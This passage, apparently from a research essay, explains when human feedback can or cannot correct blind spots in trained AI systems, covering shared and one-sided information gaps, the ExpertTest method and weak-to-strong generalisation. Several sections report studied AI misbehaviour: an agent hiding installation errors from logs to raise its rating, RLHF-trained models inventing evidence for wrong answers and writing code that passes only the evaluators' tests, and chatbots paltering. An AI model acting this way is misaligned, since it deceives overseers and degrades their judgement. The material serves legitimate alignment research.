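Training on the labels must also reward the network for making the distinction. If a reward model learning to predict the evaluator's labels begins to separate scenes with an ambulance from scenes without one, its loss falls by exactly I(U; H | Z) bits. The figures in the table therefore also measure the incentive to learn to recognise ambulances. This incentive is 0.29 bits per label if the evaluator always notices them, 0.045 if the evaluator notices one in five, and zero if the evaluator never does, because the best prediction is then "approve" whether or not the scene contains an ambulance.

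So the conclusion holds even if the network's representation can change. The network might learn to recognise ambulances for some other reason, such as having seen them in earlier training data. But the evaluator's labels would not have caused that change, and they would still reward the car for driving past.

### Consequences that come to light later

An evaluator who misses something at first may discover it from the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see each product's full details, but customers had to ask for them, and some had a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The researchers trained one version on feedback given straight after the conversation and another on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. A language model played the customers during training, and 200 people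 then took part in a test.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have met the requirement. People were about equally happy with both chatbots at first, so their immediate ratings didn't reflect the difference in true utility.

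Hindsight helps because the outcome depends on the missing feature. Once the evaluator knows the outcome, the second premise no longer holds. The argument therefore covers only labels that people give before they know the outcome.

But evaluators often won't learn of the consequences. Someone reviewing a car's footage is unlikely to hear that an ambulance reached the hospital late. The man whose robot fills his pillbox wrongly may feel ill without suspecting the pills. Even in the shopping study, people who decided not to buy anything learned nothing new. The chatbot in that study also had the product details all along, so it only needed an incentive to report them truthfully.

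Simulated consequences also fail to correct a shared blind spot if the simulator has it too. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can come from the AI's own model of the world, because the chatbot then cannot improve its score by misleading the customer. This addresses deception, but the simulation still omits anything missing from the AI's model. If that model does not include ambulances, for example, the simulation will never show one arriving late.

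### Features that evaluators notice but underrate

The argument shows that a policy cannot learn from labels to treat two kinds of case differently if nothing that affects the labels differs between them. This is a narrower claim than "human feedback can't fix blind spots". It does not apply when evaluators notice the feature that distinguishes the cases but give it too little weight, because the labels then vary with the feature and so carry information about it.

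The weaker claim that labels teach the evaluators' weighting rather than the correct one does hold. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of US government aid for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and prefer to read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which greatly disadvantages the few who need it. Suppose that 80 per cent of the comparisons go against mentioning it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for leaving it out will be about 1.39 higher than the reward for including it, and further comparisons from the same mix of students only make that figure more precise. The researchers also prove that when something hidden affects people's choices, no method can always work out from comparisons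 alone which option is better on average, even with unlimited data.

In the grant example, the 20 per cent who disagree are at least a sign that something is wrong. There is no such sign when every evaluator underrates the feature in the same way. If they all see the ambulance but think slowing down is enough, their labels can improve a car that used to ignore ambulances by teaching it to slow down, but the car would still not pull over.

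## How to test whether a human judgement adds information

Checking whether an evaluator or a policy is more accurate can mislead developers who suspect that the two share a blind spot. A doctor, for example, may predict less accurately than a risk score and still know something the score leaves out, such as that the patient takes blood thinners.

### Accuracy and information

Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with an artificial forecasting task in which the outcome is

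Y = X + U + noise.

The algorithm's only input is X, so its best forecast is X. The expert sees both X and U but uses only their signs. The expert's forecast is sign(X) + sign(U) plus a random error, where sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. X is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, U is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the noise and the expert's random error each have a variance of 1.

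| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Algorithm: X | 1.33 |
| Expert who uses the signs of X and U | 2.67 |
| The same expert's forecast, rescaled to fit as well as possible | 1.92 |
| Expert who uses only the sign of X | 2.67 |
| X + ¼ × (first expert's forecast − sign(X)) | 1.21 |

The researchers simulated the first three forecasts, and the last two figures follow from the same assumptions. The first expert's error is twice the algorithm's, yet adding a little of that expert's forecast to X gives a better forecast than X alone. The expert who ignores U has exactly the same error as the one who uses it but can't improve the algorithm at all, so comparing their accuracy wouldn't show which expert to keep.

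Similarly, according to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a more accurate AI system may add little for the person it advises if it has only become better at what that person already knows.

### ExpertTest, step by step

Nobody has a record of U outside an artificial example, so Alur and colleagues look for its effect on the expert's judgements. Their null hypothesis is that the outcome Y and the judgement Ŷ are independent given the algorithm's inputs X, or I(Y; Ŷ | X) = 0 in the notation used for shared gaps.

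Their procedure, ExpertTest, has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Calculate the expert's loss on these cases, meaning how far the judgements are from the outcomes.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgements but leave the outcomes where they are. Then recalculate the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and count how often the shuffled judgements did at least as well as the real ones.

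If the expert uses only X, swapping their judgements on two cases with the same X is as likely to reduce the loss as to increase it. If the real judgements have a lower loss than almost all the shuffled ones, the expert must have used something beyond X to tell the paired cases apart. The proportion from step 4 is the p-value, and we reject the null hypothesis if it is small.

With 1,000 forecasts from the artificial task, the test detected the expert's use of U in 94 per cent of simulations. When U was among the inputs, so there was nothing to detect, the test gave a false positive in 3 per cent.

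The test can miss real expertise when the sample is small. In another simulation, the two outcomes in each pair always differed, and the expert had to match them to the right cases. With 1,200 cases, the test usually detected an expert who matched them correctly 60 per cent of the time. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75 per cent of the time to be detected as reliably. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence of a shared gap unless the sample is large.

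Poorly matched pairs cause the opposite error. When the researchers paired up all 500 cases in a task with three continuous inputs, the test concluded every time that the simulated expert used other information, even though it used only those inputs. The paired cases differed enough for the expert to tell them apart by those inputs alone. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if the inputs are continuous, a test that limits such false alarms for every possible distribution can't detect any dependence better than chance. ExpertTest avoids this limit by assuming that experts treat cases with nearly equal inputs in nearly the same way.

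### Doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments at three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard guide to whether such patients need hospital care, uses nine characteristics, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days after being sent home.

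Doctors admitted 86 per cent of patients, but only about 42 per cent had one of these outcomes. Their decisions were right 55 per cent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time and would have included 98 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99 per cent.

The score was slightly more accurate than the doctors. But when the researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2 (p < 0.001). The doctors could therefore tell apart some patients whom the score could not, although all the evidence for this comes from 44 pairs, because swapping made no difference in the other 956.

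The score rounds measurements into bands while doctors see the exact values, but this difference probably doesn't explain the result. When the researchers matched patients on the exact measurements instead, the count was 36 to 6. None of these pairs was identical, but most were very close.

The finding still depends on those nine characteristics, and a model that also used patients' medication lists might capture some of what the doctors knew. The test also assumes that the doctors' decisions didn't affect the outcomes. A patient on a ward may be more likely to receive urgent treatment than one at home, although a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided on that treatment.

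### What a rejection leaves open

If judgements do affect outcomes, the test can reject even when the expert knows nothing extra. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to advisers at Georgia State University, who used an algorithm's warnings to decide how to help students. They found five kinds of intervention that were related to students' later results in ways the algorithm's data couldn't explain. The advisers' notes on personal and financial problems suggest they used extra information. But if an intervention works, the students who receive it will do better even if advisers choose them by lottery. Schechtman and colleagues show that observational data alone can't establish that advisers chose well. Labels on recorded footage avoid this problem because they can't change what happened.

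Even if the test shows that a label adds information, that information may not be worth acting on. If driving past an ambulance is 50 times as bad as stopping for no reason, the car should stop whenever the chance of an ambulance is above about 2 per cent. In the look-alike scenes, the chance is still about 4 per cent even after an approval from the evaluator who notices one ambulance in five. Developers who know this would make the car stop whether or not the evaluator approves, so the label makes no difference to the decision.

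Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. They combined a model's predictions with the judgements of five radiologists on five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. The radiologists' judgements improved the predictions on average. They changed the best decision for at least some patients in all 25 pairs when a missed case and a false alarm were counted as equally bad, but in only 7 when a false alarm was counted as five times as bad.

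### Cases that look alike to an algorithm

ExpertTest can show that doctors' judgements add information, but it is much less useful for identifying which patients to consult them about. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups with identical inputs. Most groups had only a handful of patients, too few to judge the doctors' contribution.

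Their solution is to form larger groups using a looser standard called algorithmic indistinguishability. Developers first choose a class of algorithms that they could realistically use. A group of cases S is indistinguishable to that class if, for every algorithm f in it,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so the condition means that no algorithm in the class is much use for predicting the outcome within the group. The inputs can differ, as long as the differences don't help these algorithms.

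The next step is to check whether the human judgement tracks the outcome within the group. If its covariance with the outcome is c, a simple linear prediction from the judgement has a mean squared error at least 4c² − 2α lower than that of any algorithm in the class. With c = 0.1 and a negligible α, the improvement is at least 0.04. The person doesn't need extra data for this, because they may get more out of the same inputs than the algorithms do.

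*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied the idea to 500 chest X-rays and eight leading algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. Three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms overall. All eight algorithms reported a collapse in the same 148 patients (29.6 per cent). Within that group, the radiologists correctly cleared 19 to 48 per cent of the patients without a collapse, although they missed 7 to 27 per cent of those with one. Human judgement was therefore useful overall in a group containing 29.6 per cent of patients, but it corrected the diagnoses of a much smaller share.

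In the same paper, people guessed from group photographs whether the group had just solved an escape-room puzzle. The best-performing group of participants was right 67.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.2 per cent for a model that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people. Even so, people's guesses were related to the result within every set of photographs that the chosen class of algorithms, small decision trees, could not usefully separate.

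For the bleeding patients, the method reduced the 669 groups to seven. The doctors' decisions still contained some predictive information, but adding them to the predictions reduced the mean squared error on new patients only from 0.144 to 0.136, not a significant improvement. Consulting doctors in one of the seven groups would have automated 86 per cent of decisions and cut the share of low-risk patients admitted unnecessarily from 77.0 to 53.6 per cent. But it would have caught only 97.4 per cent of the patients who needed admission, below the 99 per cent expected under clinical guidelines.

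### Applying the test to a trained policy

Developers who want to test whether an evaluator's labels add information have to decide what to hold fixed. For a language model, the raw input is often the wrong choice. Suppose the model and the evaluator read the same piece of code. The text already determines whether the code works, so once the text is held fixed, the evaluator's judgement can't add anything. The test would show no extra information even if the evaluator had spotted a bug that the model missed.

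| What the test holds fixed | What a rejection suggests |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs | The evaluator has information that no model could get from these inputs. |
| The policy's representation | The evaluator makes a useful distinction that the policy doesn't make, even if the inputs would allow it. |
| The policy's output | The evaluator's judgement could improve the answer, but the policy may have the information internally and not be using it. |

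Holding the output fixed is the easiest option. Alur and colleagues did the equivalent by matching bleeding patients on their final score instead of its nine inputs, and the count across 1,000 pairs was 36 to 3. Exact matching rarely works for a neural network's representation, which may consist of thousands of numbers. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes an alternative, comparing the performance of a predictor trained on a baseline with that of one trained on the baseline plus an extra signal. Here the baseline would be the policy's representation and the extra signal would be the human label. If the label improves predictions on new cases, it adds information that this kind of predictor couldn't extract from the representation.

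In the ambulance example, the test could separate the evaluator who notices one ambulance in five from the one who occasionally presses the wrong button, even if both object to 10 of the 1,000 scenes. If developers pair the scenes at random, nine or ten of the first evaluator's objections will fall in pairs with one ambulance and one ordinary scene. Swapping the labels in any of these pairs increases the loss, so the shuffled labels will achieve a loss as low as the real ones less than once in 500 tries. For the second evaluator, swaps reduce the loss about as often as they increase it. But to calculate the loss, the developers have to know which scenes contained an ambulance.

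### Open-ended answers and the need for a sound reference

Open-ended answers make it harder to match cases and to measure outcomes. In the theory behind ExpertTest, halving the distance between paired cases requires about 2ᵈ times as many cases, where d is the number of inputs. That is 512 times as many for nine inputs and over a million times as many for twenty. Numerical representations of text often have hundreds of dimensions or more.

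Some newer tests can handle such representations. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) reports that people's quality ratings of chatbot answers were still related to the answers' content after adjusting for length and the number of annotations, so people were responding to more than length. But the test used the ratings as its outcome, so it can't show whether people were responding to the right things.

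For many open-ended answers, the only available outcome is another person's opinion, which can make the test give the wrong result in two ways. If the reference evaluator never notices ambulances, the objections of someone who does will look like mistakes. If two evaluators both object to driving near red trees, and the policy doesn't represent the colour of trees, its representation can't explain why their labels agree. The test will then reject the null hypothesis even though the evaluators share only a quirk.

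The X-ray results are open to this second problem. The "truth" was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so a mistake that radiologists tend to share would count as knowledge the algorithms lacked. The escape-room study had a better reference, because each group had either escaped or not.

Feedback from a judge with a blind spot can also do harm. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI system revised its work using feedback from a language model that couldn't see the relevant material. On instruction-following tasks, the system did worse than a copy that received no feedback, and its performance fell with each further round.

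### Do users notice what language models miss?

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* found that a model judged less accurately where it needed feedback to repair a fault. It also measured how much the feedback helped. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail, in answers to 500 difficult questions. The same model wrote the "user" feedback explaining how to fix each error. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers with and without that feedback. A second experiment used 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations.

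A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had resolved the problem. In a separate comparison, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback resolved the problem and the other did not.

| Errors and revising model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Judge preferred the resolved answer |
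|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

The paper's main text gives somewhat lower figures for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, 42.7 and 77.9 per cent, but the gain is similar.

Feedback clearly helped the models fix planted errors, but much of the benefit came from telling them the solution. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose by about 3 percentage points instead of 9 when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The planted-error feedback also came from a model that knew exactly what it had changed, so it isn't evidence of what real users notice.

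The reference judgement also depended on the feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro decided whether a revision had resolved the problem by reading the feedback and checking whether the revision had addressed it. This is reasonable for planted errors, because the feedback described a known change. Human annotators largely agreed with Gemini's decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

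In the real conversations, users could be wrong, and a revision that followed bad advice could still count as a success. Kappa was only 0.24 for these conversations. This also weakens the most striking figure in the table, 34.0 per cent, because some of the answers the judge rejected may not have been better. The title's "can not detect" is too strong even for the planted errors, because Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of them without help.

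The real conversations suggest that users supply information the models lack, but a firmer test would need an outcome that doesn't depend on the feedback. For programming questions, researchers could run each revision against tests that neither the user nor the models had seen.

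## When the model represents what the evaluator misses

Evaluators can also lack information that the model has. Suppose the pillbox robot gets a sharper camera and can now read the letters on the tablets, while its owner still isn't wearing his glasses. This is the case in the earlier two-by-two table where only the policy has the feature.

The robot may well start out filling the box correctly. But if a careful job, which means reading every tablet, takes ten minutes and a careless one takes five, and the owner sees no difference in the result, he will probably give the careless job a higher score. Training will then teach the robot to stop reading the letters. With the new camera, the owner's ratings therefore cause the robot's mistakes rather than just leaving them in place, as they did with the old one.

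The same asymmetry sometimes has a better outcome, because a model with the information the evaluator lacks can become more accurate than the labels it learned from.

### Feedback on what the evaluator believes happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a mathematical account of one-sided gaps. In its model, the policy sees everything that happens, while the evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log file. The evaluator considers what might have produced the observation, gives each possibility a probability, and averages their values:

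apparent value of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Here o is the observation, s is a possible course of events, G(s) is the true value of s to the evaluator, and B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator gives s after seeing o. The evaluator chooses between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent values in place of rewards.

Standard RLHF does not account for the evaluator's guesswork and treats a judgement about the log as a judgement about what the agent did. With enough comparisons, the reward model therefore learns apparent value, and training favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

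### An installation that fails quietly

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 point. The agent gains 10 points if CUDA installs and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also use a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If it hides a failure this way, it loses 6 points instead, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

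Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or it may have hidden a failure, which is worth −5. An evaluator who considers both equally likely will value the log at −2. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and the evaluator values it correctly. Hiding a failure therefore raises the evaluator's estimate from −4 to −2 while lowering the actual value from −4 to −5.

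A successful installation is worth 11 in total whether or not the agent used the command, so the averages are as follows.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, even though this evaluator is fairly suspicious. An evaluator would prefer honest logging only if they were more than 83 per cent sure that a log with no error messages concealed a failure.

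More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure would value stopping at −4.4, but would value trying to install CUDA and logging the result at −2.5. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator rates an open failure above silence. A more trusting evaluator would teach it to attempt the installation and hide the failure. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, standard RLHF doesn't lead to the right choice, however trusting or suspicious the evaluator is.

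### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The paper calls these two failures overestimation error and underestimation error. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, counting cases where it doesn't as zero. Its underestimation error is the average amount by which true value exceeds apparent value, counted the same way.

A policy exhibits *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher. In the first CUDA example, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition concerns the effect on the evaluator and doesn't require intent to deceive.

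A policy exhibits *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error but a lower true value. Attempting the hopeless installation removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The main theorem compares a truly optimal policy with one that is optimal under RLHF. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, the RLHF policy must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal one. This follows because moving from the truly optimal policy to the RLHF policy raises apparent value and lowers true value, so apparent value minus true value increases. That difference equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so overestimation must have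 risen, underestimation must have fallen, or both.

The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, and that RLHF has enough comparisons to learn apparent value exactly and then finds the best policy for it. It also assumes that the evaluator has fixed values and follows the choice formula, which the researchers call optimistic. In practice, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy may stop training well short of the policy in the theorem, so the theorem shows the direction in which training pushes a model but not how far a real model will go.

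### Beliefs about what the agent can do

An evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly could work out how often a failure had occurred when the log showed none. *When Your AIs Deceive You* points out that apparent and true value would then be equal on average. Real evaluators have only a rough idea of how an agent behaves, and training keeps changing that behavior.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied a related gap, in which evaluators misjudge the agent's abilities. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one well away from it. An evaluator who expects perfect driving will prefer the short road. If the car steers imprecisely, training on that preference may send it over the edge. Their preference model keeps the logistic formula but bases each choice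 on how good an action would be if the agent then behaved as the evaluator expects.

The ideal belief, on this account, is the one whose comparisons lead to the best policy that training can reach. It need not be a belief that the agent is perfect. The researchers prove that if the evaluator's estimate of an action's long-run value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, the bound is ten times δ. The proof covers noise-free comparisons of single steps and a simple policy that follows all of them.

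They also trained agents in a simulated grid with a cliff. An agent that never moved at random earned an average of 7.92 with labels that assumed perfect control, but 3.47 with labels that assumed half its moves would be random. An agent whose moves really were random half the time benefited less from accurate labels, earning −7.36 with them and −8.45 with labels that assumed perfect control. With 10 per cent random moves, labels that assumed perfect control did better than accurate ones, so matching the labels to the agent's ability was usually but not always best.

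To see whether beliefs affect real people's preferences, the researchers analysed how 138 participants chose between pairs of simulated driving clips, one faster and one more cautious. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, others had watched it crash, and a third group had watched neither. Those who saw the crashes chose caution more often than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis also included only answers that participants said they were extremely confident about.

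Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about an agent's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour as training continues. This takes little effort and would also help the evaluator in the CUDA example, who needs to know how often the agent hides errors.

### What feedback reveals when developers know the evaluator's view

Developers can do better if they know what the evaluator sees and believes. They can then look for true values that would explain the evaluator's choices, instead of treating apparent value as true value. Sometimes only one set of values fits those choices.

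A second example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* shows how this works. An agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work, which adds 5 points if the installation succeeds. By default, the log records only NumPy errors. A log that mentions only Python could therefore mean that NumPy installed successfully, for a total of 6, or that the agent never tried, for a total of 1. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure of success values the log at

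0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5.

Standard RLHF would teach the agent to stop after Python, because it would get a reward of 5.5 for work worth 1. But developers who know about the 90 per cent can reverse the calculation. They can learn from comparisons involving other, unambiguous logs that stopping is worth 1, then calculate that a successful NumPy installation is worth (5.5 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 6, which is correct. In this example, feedback determines the value of every course of events up to a constant, and adding the same constant to every value doesn't change which policy is best.

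The CUDA example is different because, as explained earlier, the evaluator's comparisons determine only the average value of two kinds of successful installation, one with the command that hides errors and one without it. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, that average is 11, so the values could both be 11, or they could be 111 with the command and −89 without it. A developer who happened to choose the second pair would train the agent to use the command.

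According to the general theorem, feedback determines true values up to a constant and an *ambiguity*. The ambiguity consists of every change to the rewards whose effects average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation. If no such change affects the value of any course of events, the ambiguity disappears.

The researchers tested this in four simulated settings where standard RLHF produced the wrong policy. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. Ambiguity also remained in the fourth setting, where the method still produced a policy that hid errors.

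Developers will rarely know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. The paper proves that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small mistakes about beliefs cause only small mistakes about values. How small they have to be depends on the case. If developers in the NumPy example assumed the evaluator was 80 per cent sure of success instead of 90, they would infer that a successful installation is worth about 6.6 instead of 6. But an evaluator who was only 10 per cent sure would value the same log at 1.5, and developers who assumed 5 per cent instead of 10 would infer that a successful installation is worth 11.

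### Features the evaluator believes are present

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, since people don't normally assign probabilities to every possible course of events. The true value of an outcome is the amount of each feature multiplied by its worth to the evaluator, added up over all features. The evaluator's score is the same sum, but with the amounts the evaluator *believes* are present.

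A human belief model lists the features, their true amounts, the amounts the evaluator would believe are present after each observation, and any known restrictions on what the features could be worth. The model is *complete* if the evaluator's scores leave only one possible value for each outcome.

Completeness doesn't require the evaluator to be right every time. In one example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code. One contains a security vulnerability, but the evaluator sees none in any of the four. A reward function that favours vulnerabilities therefore fits the scores as well as one that penalises them.

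Suppose a fifth piece of code has a vulnerability that the evaluator notices, but is otherwise valid, and it scores −9. The code with the missed vulnerability scores 1 because the evaluator thinks it is simply valid. Being valid must then be worth 1 and a vulnerability −10, so the true value of the code with the missed vulnerability is −9 rather than 1.

This result is appealing because the evaluator has to recognise the feature in only some cases, but something else has to recognise it in the others. If the policy can detect the vulnerability that the evaluator missed, developers may be able to use that information to correct the score. If the policy misses it too, nothing indicates that the score needs correcting.

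### When the evaluator's features are unknown

Nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model could replace the true one. A model *covers* the true one if it can reproduce both the true values and the evaluator's scores, whatever worth the evaluator gives each feature. The two models can use different features. If a covering model is also complete, any rewards within it that fit the scores will give the correct values.

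In one example, a hand has to press a button in a small grid. The evaluator cares whether the hand is over the button, but not about the scene's orientation. A model that tracks exact positions covers the evaluator's simpler model, and the position-tracking model is complete if developers allow only rewards that ignore orientation. Without this restriction, it still covers the evaluator's model, but the scores no longer determine the true values. A broader model is therefore more likely to include what the evaluator cares about, but may need more feedback or prior knowledge to rule out wrong answers.

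For practical use, the paper proposes taking the features from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model. Other researchers have found that linear maps can turn such representations into features that people understand, so a similar map might recover an evaluator's features. That map would have to reproduce both what happened and what the evaluator believed happened.

The paper does not test this proposal. The proposal would fail if the pretrained model had the same blind spot as the policy, because no map can recover a feature that the model's representations leave out.

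### An experiment on misleading answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They used two models with about seven billion parameters each, which was small even then. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

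For the question-answering task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared how people judged the models before and after RLHF.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a reward model based on human judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other using one based on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed two simple tests, which they chose to imitate how the students checked programs.

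| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while the models became hardly any more accurate. With the task-specific reward, people ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after it, so neither group had become careless.

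The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the students' tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

### Did the model have the missing information?

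These results resemble deceptive inflation, but the theory assumes that the policy has information the evaluator lacks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that this assumption mostly did not hold for the question-answering task. The training program had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. For most questions, then, both the policy and the reward model lacked the text needed to answer.

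A policy in this position can't learn which answer is right, but it can learn that quotations and confident arguments earn a higher reward. So training can also make errors more persuasive when the policy and the evaluator share the gap, as long as the answers have other features that the reward model scores highly.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both it and the policy the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent throughout the original experiment. When they took the full passages away again, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone was not enough to produce the original pattern.

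Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often can't check everything. But their paper didn't mention these choices, and withholding the passage from the policy doesn't simulate a limit on the evaluator. The critics found that the setup also cut short about a third of the programming prompts, but they didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The error rates are still evidence that people can become worse at judging a model after RLHF, but they are weak evidence that the question-answering model was exploiting information it had and the evaluators lacked.

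*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar rise in approval and misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of answers received the top rating, a 48 per cent increase. In the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These measurements of the model's writing don't by themselves establish what information it had.

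The shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings is a clearer case of a one-sided gap, because it had product details its customers lacked.

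## When a student model corrects its supervisor's errors

A model sometimes becomes more accurate than the labels it learned from, which is the best reason to doubt that it must learn its evaluator's mistakes. Researchers call this effect weak-to-strong generalisation. In most of their experiments, the evaluator is a small model, called the supervisor, whose labels are used to train a larger model, called the student.

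### GPT-2 as a supervisor for GPT-4

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment at OpenAI to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on the true labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels to find its ceiling, meaning how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their main measure was

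gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 and the ceiling model 90, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would recover none of it.

With a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language benchmarks. On reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, later repeated the language experiments with Llama 3 8B as the student and a supervisor one-sixteenth its size. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

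Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model already represents many tasks well, so the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which task to do. Students also benefit from imitating the supervisor imperfectly. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once, because it was beginning to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

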